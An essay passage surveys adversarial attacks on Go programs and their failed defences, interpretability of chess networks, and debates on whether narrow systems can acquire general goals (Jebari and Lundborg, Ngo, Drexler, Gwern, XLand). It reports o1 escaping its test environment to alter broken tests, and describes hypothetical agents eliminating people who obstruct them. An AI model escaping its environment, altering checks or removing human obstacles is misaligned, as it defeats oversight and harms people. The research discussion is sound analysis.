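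The weakness is now well known among professionals. In August 2026, the champion Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotically and pretending to be stupid, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). Ke, who lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, was sure he would have won that match if he had known this. The evidence for that comes only from later programs of the same type.

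### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest version, even when KataGo made only 32 visits a move. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47 per cent of games against that version at 4,096 visits.

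Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, asked whether any simple defence would last. Go seemed a favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and a human can explain to a novice how to avoid the trap. The researchers tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each one.

They first examined later versions of KataGo, which had learned from more than twice as many of Wu's ring positions. For the second defence, they trained KataGo and the adversary in turn over nine rounds. KataGo played the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its training games and itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo.

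The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, in which any point on the board can directly influence any other. The program won two of three games against professionals.

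| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% | not stated |
| Nine-round arms race, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine-round arms race, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | not stated |

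The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Training against a known attack also took little computation, whereas finding the attacks for the arms race took 18 times as much. But each defence protected the program against the rings it had met in training and not against others that a human would consider almost identical.

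A network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers has since done somewhat better, as *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports. The original adversary won 24 per cent of 720 games that started from positions already containing a ring, compared with 70 per cent against a purely convolutional network. Ju and colleagues did not test their design against a new adversary trained to beat it, the test that the other defences failed.

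### Why self-play left the gap

Losing a game helps correct a network's wrong evaluation of a position only if the game reaches that position and the opponent exploits the error. In self-play, both sides use the same network. If it rates a threatened ring of stones as safe, it does so even when playing the side that could capture the ring, so the search seldom explores the capture. The mistake therefore causes few losses, and training does little to correct it.

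Idealised forms of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. But Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and KataGo's 57 million games covered only a tiny fraction of them. Wang and colleagues point out that self-play tends to find the easy exploits and teach the program to resist them, so the exploits that remain are ones a copy of the program would be unlikely to try.

Wu gives a more specific diagnosis in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the defence experiments. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network has little data about them. Self-play explores ordinary fights between large groups fairly well, but what the network learns from them does not carry over to rings. Rings also vary enormously in size, in whether they enclose a safe space of their own or another ring, and in how many liberties the groups inside and outside them have, and an adversary only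 has to find one variety that the network gets wrong.

The 91 per cent result in the table came from a different blind spot with a similar cause. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. KataGo trained with that rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Yet Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions are the same whichever version of the rule is in force. The choice of version matters in so few positions that the network has not learned to recognize them.

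People who improve a program by testing it against itself can leave similar gaps. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a blocked chess position in which White has extra pieces but no way through. A person can tell that it is a draw. Stockfish, the conventional chess program that AlphaZero beat, rates White as clearly winning until its search nears the point where the game would be drawn after fifty moves without progress. As one reader of the post explained, Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a long series of games between versions of the program. Versions with code to recognise blocked positions have not won enough of those games to justify the added complexity.

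The convolutional network that lost 70 per cent of its games in Ju and colleagues' test had learned by imitating a million games between strong human players, so self-play is not solely to blame. Expert games, whether played by humans or programs, seem to contain too few rings for such a network to learn from. Human players have also seen few rings, but they can count a ring's liberties as they would any other group's, and KataGo has not learned such a general rule.

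The adversary used a search method and optimiser similar to those that had left the weakness in KataGo. It found the weakness because it trained against an opponent that was not a copy of itself. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest training against a varied population of opponents, some of which might discover rings on their own.

### What researchers have found inside the networks

Studies of chess networks show that networks of this kind contain much more than memorised patterns, although KataGo's losses might suggest otherwise.

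McGrath and colleagues, in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. When the network evaluates a position, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. The researchers used regression to test whether they could calculate human concepts, such as how exposed a king is, from the activations alone. They could for many concepts, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward human-like play. Many of the concepts became possible to calculate at around the same stage of training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly.

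This method, known as probing, shows that information is present in a network but not that the network uses it. Jenner and colleagues went further in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) by interfering with the network's calculation. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program trained like AlphaZero, and switched off its tree search so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They selected tactical puzzles that have one best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

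The main technique, activation patching, replaces some of the network's activations with those from a different position and measures how much its preference for the correct move changes. Replacing the activations for squares where pieces would land later in the best line had an unusually large effect. The researchers also found links that carry information between the squares of later and earlier moves. Blocking just one of these links greatly reduced the network's preference for the correct move. The network was therefore using information about future moves to choose the present one.

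Jenner and colleagues do not know exactly what algorithm the network uses, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, though how it does so varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on puzzles whose solutions the network in some sense forgets, and concluded that in these puzzles learned preferences override look-ahead in determining the move.

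Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's network to find out why it has trouble with rings. They took a position from a real game and changed the colour of one stone, which broke the ring without changing who was ahead, which groups were alive or what the best moves were. KataGo's evaluation changed sharply. Each of the 256 channels in the network's 26th layer is a grid of numbers covering the board, and two or three of them changed across the whole board. Training on ring positions altered the same channels. KataGo's network seems to represent whether a group forms a ring, and that representation leads it to the wrong conclusion.

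### Four kinds of understanding

Whether such programs understand their games depends on what "understand" means. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues distinguish accounts of understanding based on what a system can do from accounts based on what is inside it. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other uses the equation for falling bodies, which ignores air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. Someone who equates understanding with test scores would prefer the table, but someone who cares how a system reaches its answers would prefer the equation, because it captures how distance depends on time.

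The evidence from Go and chess makes it useful to distinguish four things: reliable performance in unusual situations, an internal model that drives a system's choices, knowledge that the system or others can explain and reuse elsewhere, and a grasp of what the system's symbols mean.

KataGo's average results are far above any human's, but it does not perform reliably. An opponent who steers the game into a chosen situation can beat it with a plan that a beginner would see through.

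The patching experiments suggest that Leela has an internal model, at least for the tactical puzzles that Jenner and colleagues chose. A system can get good results without a coherent model. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, the researcher Keyon Vafa describes training a model on street directions in Manhattan. Its routes were accurate 99 per cent of the time, but the map Vafa's team reconstructed from them contained invented roads and leaps across Central Park. A system can also have a model that influences its choices and still fail, as KataGo does when it represents a ring and misjudges it.

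The best evidence for knowledge that someone can explain and reuse comes from Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They found that AlphaZero's chess games contain features missing from human games. They then searched its network for concepts people might not know, using its training history to pick out complex positions, and chose example positions to illustrate each concept. Four of the world's top grandmasters studied the examples and afterwards did better on positions that called for the same concepts. With only four players, the study shows that such teaching is possible but doesn't measure how well it works in general.

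In that experiment, though, the researchers found the concepts, the grandmasters worked out how to apply them, and they applied them only to chess. AlphaZero could not explain a concept or use it in another game. The ring attack was easier for people to learn from a machine. Pelrine learned it from game records, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation. KataGo, however, needed a steady supply of specially chosen training games and still learned only some of the cases.

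### The Chinese Room

The fourth kind, a grasp of meaning, is the subject of the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages written in Chinese. The person follows the instructions, which go only by the shapes of the characters, and passes back replies that make perfect sense to the people outside. It seems to them that somebody in the room understands Chinese, but the person inside understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only manipulates symbols according to their form, so running the right program cannot be enough for understanding.

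The best-known answer is the systems reply. It holds that the person in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, instructions and notes. Searle responded that the person could memorise the instructions and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who would still not know what any of the characters meant. Defenders answer that the person would then contain a second system and need not share its understanding. They add that our intuitions about someone leafing through a book are a poor guide to a process that would need billions of steps.

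Philosophers have not settled the dispute. The systems reply is clearly right that a whole can have abilities its parts lack. AlphaGo Zero, for example, was far stronger with search than its network was alone. Searle could accept this, because his argument is about meaning and sets no limit on how well the room performs.

### What a widening capability would need

For the same reason, Searle's argument cannot show that self-improvement must stop at some level of ability. The thought experiment works only if the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If the room lacks a grasp of meaning, this doesn't affect its answers, and a system could keep adding new abilities without ever grasping meaning in Searle's sense.

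The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not. Lacking that connection could well limit what a system can do. If it does, the system will give worse answers about the world than people do, and a test can detect that as unreliable performance or a faulty internal model. If the lack never affects the system's answers, it cannot limit what the system can do.

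Unreliable performance in unusual situations is a more serious obstacle. A system that keeps taking on new kinds of tasks will keep meeting situations that its earlier training did not cover. KataGo shows that a system's evaluations in such situations can be badly wrong and extremely confident, and its self-play games did not reveal the error. If a system used its own evaluations to choose which results to learn from, such errors would enter the next round of training.

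A system with gaps of this kind can still be formidable. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence* points out that Stockfish easily beats every human player despite misjudging positions that a beginner can assess, and argues that a broader AI could likewise overpower people without matching them at everything. How much a gap matters depends on how often new tasks expose it and whether anyone is looking for it. A self-improvement loop could also search for its own gaps, as the arms race did, but in Go that search used far more resources than any other part of the process and never found them all.

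An internal model matters mainly because it can make performance more reliable. The equation for falling bodies gives an answer for times missing from the table, and a program that counted liberties by one rule would not need separate training for every kind of ring. A system without such a model would have to be trained on each case, which becomes less feasible as its range of tasks grows.

General capability includes handling tasks outside a system's training, so it most directly requires knowledge that the system can reuse. Explaining that knowledge helps but is not essential, because a system could apply what it had learned to a new task without being able to put it into words. AlphaZero's chess network contained ideas that were new to grandmasters, but none of those ideas could help its shogi network.

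## Whether a system like AlphaZero could acquire general goals

A system could have knowledge that applies to many tasks but never use it, because nothing leads the system to attempt those tasks. AlphaZero only looks for good moves. Some writers on AI risk have worried that a program built for one task might start pursuing wider aims once it became intelligent enough, without anyone intending it. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned against letting goal-directed behaviour "emerge spontaneously and haphazardly from the implementation of powerful search processes".

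*Artificial superintelligence and its limits* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2020) argues that a specialised system cannot turn itself into a general agent, with AlphaZero as the main example. The argument concerns a system's goals rather than its skill, so if it is sound, it holds however good AlphaZero becomes at chess.

### Beliefs, desires and general agents

The argument relies on the belief–desire model, a widely accepted account of action that philosophers often trace to David Hume. An agent's beliefs represent how the world is, and its desires determine what it tries to bring about. Jebari and Lundborg compare beliefs to a map and desires to destinations. A better map helps a traveller reach a destination but does not supply one.

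On one view, we can attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour we can predict better by doing so, which may include a bacterium. To desire an outcome, on this view, is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Because this requires no feelings or consciousness, the argument does not depend on the dispute over Searle's Chinese Room.

A general agent is one that can act in a diverse set of situations. One way to measure a set's diversity is to take the average difference between each member and the member most like it. A million chess positions score low because almost every position closely resembles another, whereas a kitchen, a forest and a courtroom score high. Generality comes in degrees, and a dog is far more general than a thermostat. A thermostat is an extremely specialised agent, with a single instruction to switch on the air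 conditioning when its thermometer passes a certain reading. It does not aim to keep the room comfortable, so it will not close the blinds on a sunny day.

Jebari and Lundborg call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour across diverse situations. A productive desire usually does this by combining with beliefs to create more specific desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby comes to want the salad, and elsewhere the same hunger would make it want something else. AlphaZero's desire to bring the pieces on a digital board into a winning position can create only desires about that board. An agent that wanted to win chess matches would have a more productive desire, and if it knew enough about the world it would try to persuade people to play against it. The desire to make as many paper clips as possible, from a well-known thought experiment,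 is very productive. An agent with that desire might come to believe that people would interfere and then want to remove the threat.

### The argument step by step

With these terms, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent acts only if it has both beliefs and desires.
2. An agent can acquire new beliefs by learning, because the world can confirm or correct them.
3. The world cannot confirm desires in this way. An agent's new desires come either from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
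4. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
5. Unproductive desires cannot produce more productive ones.
6. Therefore no specialised agent can become a general agent through self-improvement alone.

Rain illustrates the contrast between steps 2 and 3. Someone who believes it is raining can check by looking out of the window. But nothing they see there will make them want rain unless they already want something that rain would help with, such as a good harvest.

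For step 5, Jebari and Lundborg point out that wanting to win can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but wanting to make that move could never lead it to want to win. Similarly, an AI that wanted paper clips could come to want to play chess if it thought beating AlphaZero would get it more of them, but AlphaZero has no desire that could lead it to want paper clips.

The conclusion applies only to what Jebari and Lundborg call spontaneous emergence, in which a specialised agent becomes general as a by-product of getting better at its task. In accidental emergence, researchers build an agent that has a productive desire from the beginning and mistake it for a specialised one. Their example is an imaginary system called Iron Ore AI, which wants to produce pig iron from iron ore. At first it has so few beliefs and so little intelligence that its makers think it is harmless.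 It then works out that it could make more iron if it were more intelligent, and improves itself. Eventually it learns that there is ore under human settlements, that removing the settlements is the best way to reach it, and that the residents will object, so it plans how to stop them.

### Their answers to objections

Iron Ore AI suggests the objection that existing systems might already contain a desire of this kind, which only their low intelligence keeps in check. Jebari and Lundborg reply that nobody is likely to build such a sophisticated system by mistake. They think the worry comes from crediting machines with broader aims than they have. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, follows rules such as turning at a random angle after hitting something, and the floor gets clean without the machine trying to clean it. They admit that a thorough case against accidental emergence would need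 more than this. Their reply works well for vacuum cleaners, whose rules a programmer wrote, but less well for a large neural network, because training can give a network habits that its designers do not know about, as KataGo's misjudgement of rings showed.

Another objection is that any goal will lead a sufficiently knowledgeable system to protect itself. The physicist Max Tegmark describes a game in which a program moves a character through a maze and earns points for saving sheep, while a wolf can kill the character. Tegmark suggests that the program acquires a desire to stay alive. Jebari and Lundborg answer that it has only learned which sequence of left, right, up and down moves earns the most points. They say it would not avoid other predators added to the maze, as it would if it had learned self-preservation. This is an empirical claim, and whether it holds probably depends on the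 training. A program trained with one wolf in one maze might well ignore a bear, but it is less clear what a program trained with hundreds of different predators would do.

A third group of objections compares machines with animals. Pain seems to be a simple signal, yet it teaches animals to avoid many kinds of danger, so perhaps penalties could do the same for a machine. Jebari and Lundborg reply that a chess program is penalised only for losing, and that a programmer would have to write new penalties before it could learn Tetris.

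Natural selection is a harder problem because dogs and people descend from much more specialised organisms, so at some point general agents must have come from specialised ones. Jebari and Lundborg accept this but deny that the organisms became general by themselves. Selection pressure, like a programmer, acted on them from outside, using random variation over billions of years. They add that evolutionary methods in computing are slow and inefficient unless researchers guide them, so a general machine agent is much more likely to come from deliberate design.

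Calling selection an outside influence protects the conclusion, but it means that an outside influence can create a general agent without having any intentions, by keeping some variants and discarding others. Training a neural network also changes a system repeatedly according to how well it performs, and does so far faster than evolution. If training counts as an outside influence too, the argument cannot rule out that training could turn a specialised system into a general one.

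Selection might also produce particular goals. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich discuss AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's claim that AI systems will evolve by natural selection and so acquire drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that existing systems have only narrow targets that depend on context, nothing like the fixed drives of evolved creatures. But Jebari and Lundborg's argument is about general agency, and an agent could act in many kinds of situations without wanting to survive or dominate.

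### Ngo's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo published a reply soon after the article appeared. He welcomed work on the subject but disagreed with much of the article's terminology and with the central step in its argument, about how agents acquire desires.

One disagreement concerns the word "intelligence". The 2019 preprint of the article defined it as the ability to change the world to attain one's goals. The published version gave a similar definition, an agent's ability to achieve its goals in a wide range of environments, and attributed it to the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Ngo pointed out that Legg and Hutter had written "goals", not "its goals". In their mathematical version, each environment supplies its own rewards, and the measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate. An agent that can pursue only one goal therefore scores badly, even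 if it pursues that goal very well.

The misquotation matters because Jebari and Lundborg call AlphaZero superintelligent with respect to chess. By the same reasoning, Ngo argued, a system whose only goal was never to act would be superintelligent, since it would succeed almost everywhere. So would a rock, if we said its goal was to behave like a rock. Requiring the system to outperform humans does not exclude these cases, because people are bad at doing nothing and eventually have to eat or sleep. Ngo also doubted that it is useful to attribute desires to thermostats and vacuum cleaners when we can say what people designed them to do, but regarded this as mostly a dispute about words.

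None of the six steps mentions intelligence, so Jebari and Lundborg could accept the correction and describe AlphaZero as extremely good at chess without changing their argument. Ngo's more serious objection is to the claim that an agent's desires can be reinforced only from within. If every desire has to come from an earlier one, how does an agent get its first desire in any area?

Ngo answers that the claim confuses two ways desires arise. An agent can work out that a new aim would help it achieve an old one, as the rabbit does with the salad, and so form what philosophers call an instrumental desire. A desire can also arise when something modifies the agent directly. Before training, a program for the strategy game StarCraft has random weights and no desires. The optimiser then changes the weights many times, and the program ends up trying to win without having reasoned its way there from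 an earlier desire. AlphaZero acquired its desire to win at chess in the same way.

Jebari and Lundborg allow for outside influences, so they could say that the StarCraft program's desire came from outside. Ngo also anticipated this reply. We can describe the trained policy as the agent and the optimiser as a separate thing that acts on it, or describe both as parts of a single agent. Researchers use both descriptions, and no fact about the machine makes one more correct than the other.

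If the agent is only the policy, its desires come from outside, but this is true of every trained system, including any general agent that training might produce. The argument then shows only that a policy cannot give itself general goals by thinking about chess. If the agent includes the optimiser, a change from within the agent can create desires that do not follow from any earlier desire, and step 3 is false. Spontaneous emergence also becomes hard to distinguish from accidental emergence. When training turns a policy without goals into a general agent, we can describe this either as a non-general agent developing by itself or as researchers creating a general agent without meaning to.

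Jebari and Lundborg might respond that a blank policy together with an optimiser is already a general agent, because the optimiser can improve the policy in many different circumstances. Ngo had two answers. First, the Bostrom passage they criticise is about search processes such as simulated evolution. These are also optimisers, so on this view Bostrom's example would not start from a non-general agent either. Second, Ngo thought it too much of a stretch to call either process a general agent. Both are simple and blind, but they can give rise to general agents if the training environment is complex enough.

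### Goals learned by imitation

A commenter on Ngo's reply suggested that a language model such as GPT-3 could learn to behave like an agent with many different goals, even though it is trained only to predict text. The article does not consider this possibility. The people who wrote the text have goals, and representing what a writer is trying to achieve helps a model predict what they will write next.

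Jebari and Lundborg could again reply that the goals came from outside, this time from the people who wrote the text. That reply would be consistent with step 3, but it would undermine their claim that nobody is likely to create a general agent by mistake. The text's writers did not intend to create an agent, and a developer who only wanted a good text predictor might not have either. The commenter also complained that the category of systems like Iron Ore AI is circular, because it contains the systems that turn out to have dangerous hidden agency and the article gives no way to identify them in advance.

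Acquiring human goals by imitation need not be catastrophic. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, and reject all of them. Their conclusion covers only extinction. A system could still pursue as wide a range of goals as people do without posing that danger.

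### What remains of the argument

Ngo did not discuss a weakness in the inference from unproductive desires to the impossibility of productive ones. A person whose only aim is to win one chess tournament may come to want money for travel, and money is useful in far more situations than a tournament. An instrumental desire can therefore be broader than the desire it came from, unlike the desire to move a pawn to d3.

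Jebari and Lundborg could say that the wish to win the tournament was productive all along, since with the right beliefs it could lead someone to earn money, book a hotel and sleep well. But then step 5 is true by definition, because a desire counts as productive whenever productive desires could follow from it. Knowing a system's task would no longer be enough to tell whether its desires were productive, because we would also have to know everything it might come to believe and be able to do.

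Training AlphaZero on chess would not give it general goals. The chess network's input describes a board, its output is a choice among chess moves, and its reward depends on who won. It has no way to represent a paper clip and no move that would make one. If a random change to its weights somehow encoded a goal of making paper clips, training would favour the change only if it helped the network win. This remains true if we count the optimiser as part of the agent, because the optimiser works only from games of chess.

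A policy whose inputs, actions and rewards all concern a chessboard cannot acquire other goals, however long it trains. This conclusion is narrower than Jebari and Lundborg's, since it follows from how people set up the training and does not require a general law about desires. It does not extend to a language model, which takes in text on any subject, can write commands for other software, and learned from the writing of people with all sorts of aims.

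Jebari and Lundborg considered their result good news because it suggested that people could realistically monitor and limit the creation of general agents. Even on the narrower conclusion, anyone who wants a system to remain specialised should pay attention to what it can observe, what it can do and what earns it reward.

### Drexler's alternative: many services and no general agent

Narrow systems might produce general capability together, even if none of them acquires a general goal. K. Eric Drexler proposed this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which a growing collection of systems performs tasks for people and for one another.

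Drexler uses translation as an example. A superb translator might need to know a lot about history, psychology and engineering, but each job still starts with one text and ends with another. Training that rewards both quality and efficiency would discourage the system from using computation for anything else. Drexler writes that well-optimised components "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination". He also distinguishes learning from competence. An expert who lost the ability to form new memories would still be an expert, and an AI system can do its job as fixed software while a separate process uses data from thousands of copies to prepare the next version.

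Drexler argues that if AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate AI research, since people do that too. One service might search for better network designs while others tune the training, test the results and look for security flaws. Together, these services could speed up one another's development, so recursive improvement would take place across the whole research process. Good imagined an ultraintelligent machine designing its successor, but in Drexler's account no system has to redesign itself.

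This could also give narrow systems broad abilities as a group. People have to prepare each new game for AlphaZero, but Drexler's collection would include services that do such work on request. They would interpret what the client wants, propose a design, build and test it, and monitor it in use. He defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities. By that standard, the collection would be generally intelligent even if each product could play only one game. He acknowledged that in 2019 people still had to define the range of designs that automatic methods searched, and he expected fundamental innovations to depend on human insight for some time.

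Drexler accepts that general agents are possible, but argues that there would be little practical reason to build one that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals, since services could do anything useful that it could do and would be easier to test. He still expects someone to build one unless others prevent it, and he admits that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous agents.

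Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Drexler's report compares the idea to machinery. The human body can run, lift and fight, but people built cars, cranes and guns as separate devices. The review also questions the idea, because planning a defence against nuclear attack offers few past examples to learn from, and people would approach it with common sense drawn from thousands of other subjects. Drexler answers that a broad reasoner could still be a service, but it might be easier to train one as an agent, by letting it act in simulated worlds. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), on the blog Thinking Complete, Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler at length, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

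### Gwern's case for agents

Several people who read that review in draft objected that tools tend to turn into agents, and pointed to an older essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern. The essay mainly responds to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who took Google Maps as a model for advanced AI. A tool of this kind works out the best route and displays it, whereas an agent would work out the route and drive there. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete tools for two reasons.

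The economic reason is that people are slow. If a trading program spends half its time waiting for a person to approve each decision, making the software infinitely fast can only double its overall speed. To gain more, the firm has to take the person out of the process. People may also stop adding anything useful as the software improves. In "advanced chess", in which human players consult chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

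Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a system has to find the point on a scale from 0 to 1 at which a material melts, to within 0.001. If it receives measurements at random points, it will need roughly 1,000. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining range each time by testing the middle, so ten measurements are enough. Gwern notes that in simple problems of this kind, the number of examples needed to reach an error ε can fall from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

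For harder tasks, the choice of data can decide whether a system learns at all. Random movements by a robot arm would probably include no successful grips, so a system that could only study those movements would have nothing to imitate. An agent can try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one. AlphaGo improved this way when it moved from predicting human moves to playing against itself. Gwern writes that "a tool AI cannot lift itself up by its bootstraps". Gwern also offers a simple proof that agents can never be worse than tool AIs, since an agent that gains nothing by acting can decline to act. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act.

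Companies and armies turn tools into agents because agents are more useful to them. They do it by giving systems more to observe, more to do and broader rewards, which is an outside influence in Jebari and Lundborg's sense. Despite its title, Gwern's essay does not require a tool to develop desires of its own, so Gwern could be entirely right about where AI is heading even if no chess program ever becomes anything else without human help.

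The conflict with Drexler is also smaller than it seems. Drexler's services can include agents that act in the world, such as self-driving cars, as long as their tasks have limits. Gwern's arguments show that a system often performs better when it can act and choose its own data, but not that one agent has to do everything, since one service could choose the data that another learns from.

### The agents of 2026

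AI companies now sell language models as agents that can write and test software for long periods, use other programs and divide work among several copies. This agrees with Gwern's economic argument. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories are making their models more agent-like because users want this and it makes business sense. It also argues that training for effectiveness makes systems more driven, citing OpenAI's model o1, which got out of its test environment to repair broken tests. The incident shows that a system took an unplanned route to an assigned task, but it is weaker evidence that the system had acquired a goal of its own.

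Gwern's claim about learning has a more mixed record. Reinforcement learning has added a great deal to language models, but they first gained much of their breadth by predicting a fixed collection of text, the kind of passive training that Gwern expected to fall behind. Gwern later commented on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after such training, and argued that imitation learning is a form of reinforcement learning, since the text records the actions of agents. That explains how a predictor could learn to act, but it also means people had done the early exploring.

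Drexler was right about how people mostly use these systems. Clark (2026), in *My agents are working. Are yours?*, credits him with foreseeing that people would first encounter powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable, independent agent. In *The Resource Frame*, on AI Prospects, Drexler describes current systems as having "responsive agency", because they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a prompt or a role. He attributes this to their being trained to perform tasks rather than selected for survival.

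Drexler was less accurate about how developers would build the services. He had expected specialised systems for specialised work, but one language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. He has since acknowledged that this weakens his argument that a single general system would be too complex to be worthwhile. He also acknowledges that general agents may be easier to build than he had thought, but he still sees no good reason to prefer them to a collection of agents with focused tasks.

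Jebari and Lundborg's definitions suggest that an agent that waits for instructions can be a general agent if it can act on a wide range of requests. Its disposition to do what the user asks can direct behaviour in almost any situation, because it combines with each request to create a new, specific aim, much as the rabbit's hunger does with each new source of food. This makes the disposition a highly productive desire by their definition. The system's developers instilled it deliberately by taking a model that had already learned from human writing and training it to follow instructions.

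## XLand: agents trained on very many games

AlphaZero could not acquire goals beyond the board because it was rewarded for nothing else. XLand, a simulated 3D playground that DeepMind built in 2021, changes the reward with every game. Software generates both the surroundings and the scoring rules, so one agent can train on hundreds of thousands of games. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained agents from random weights, with no human play to imitate. The trained agents could still play many games they had not encountered in training.

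### How XLand makes a game

The software makes a world by laying tiles at different heights on a grid, joining the levels with ramps, and scattering cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. A grid of 9 by 9 tiles allows more than 10¹⁶ layouts. Up to three players share a world. Each sees it from its own position, can pick up objects, and carries a gadget that either freezes an object for five seconds or removes an object or player for three seconds.

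A small formal language defines the goals. It has about 200 basic statements, each describing a relation between two things, such as one holding, seeing, being near or being on the other. A goal combines these statements with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, the seeker's goal is see(me, opponent), and the hider's is not(see(opponent, me)). With up to three alternatives of three statements each, the language can express more than 10³⁷ two-player games.

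A game lasts two minutes, or 900 time steps, and a player earns a point for every step at which its goal is true. The simulator tracks the position of everything, so it can check exactly whether any goal the language can express is true. This makes scoring as reliable as it is in Go. The agent receives its own goal but not its opponent's. It never sees its score, so it has to judge from the picture whether it is succeeding.

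### Finding games of the right difficulty

Most randomly generated games are useless for training, either because they are so hard that the agent never scores and the optimiser has nothing to reinforce, or because they are so easy that the agent has nothing left to learn. Stooke and colleagues test each proposed game by having the agent play it ten times and comparing the results with those of a policy that acts at random. The game enters training only if the random policy does badly, the agent reliably beats it, and the agent seldom gets a high score.

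Suppose the random policy must average under 5 points, the agent must beat it by more than 2 points in all ten attempts, and the agent must never score above 450. These thresholds are the paper's examples, but the games and scores below are invented.

| Proposed game | Random policy's average | Agent's ten scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the other player in an open room | 210 | 300 to 420 | Reject: luck is enough |
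| Hold a cube in plain sight | 1 | 700 to 850 | Reject: already mastered |
| Put a sphere beside a pyramid two floors up | 0 | 0 in nine games, 60 in one | Reject: too hard for now |
| Hold a sphere hidden behind a wall | 0 | 40 to 310 | Accept |

Once the agent can find the hidden sphere quickly, that game drops out of training, and by then the agent may be able to learn the game with the pyramid.

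The best thresholds also change during training, so the researchers trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds. The training program periodically compared two agents on a separate set of games. If one was clearly better, the program replaced the other with a copy of it and made small changes to the copied thresholds. In the later stages, an agent counted as better only if it did at least as well as the other at the 10th, 20th and 50th percentiles of their scores, so it could not win by excelling at a few games and failing the rest.

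Training ran through five such populations, or generations. The best agent of each generation joined the pool of opponents and partners. It also became a teacher for the next generation, whose agents began by learning to match its action probabilities. In the first two generations, agents earned reward for alternately making their goal true and false, which encouraged them to experiment with objects. From the third generation on, the reward was the ordinary score. When the researchers removed both the early reward scheme and the task filter, new agents learned no meaningful policy.

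### What the agents did in new games

The final agent scored at least one point out of a possible 900 in 95 per cent of the test games, none of which it had trained on. People could not have scored in the remaining games either, because those required such things as making an uncooperative opponent hold an object. A more demanding measure compares the agent's score with that of the best mixture of trained agents available for each goal. The agent reached at least 82 per cent of this reference score on nine-tenths of the test set. Because the reference consists of other programs, this measure does not show how the agent compares with people.

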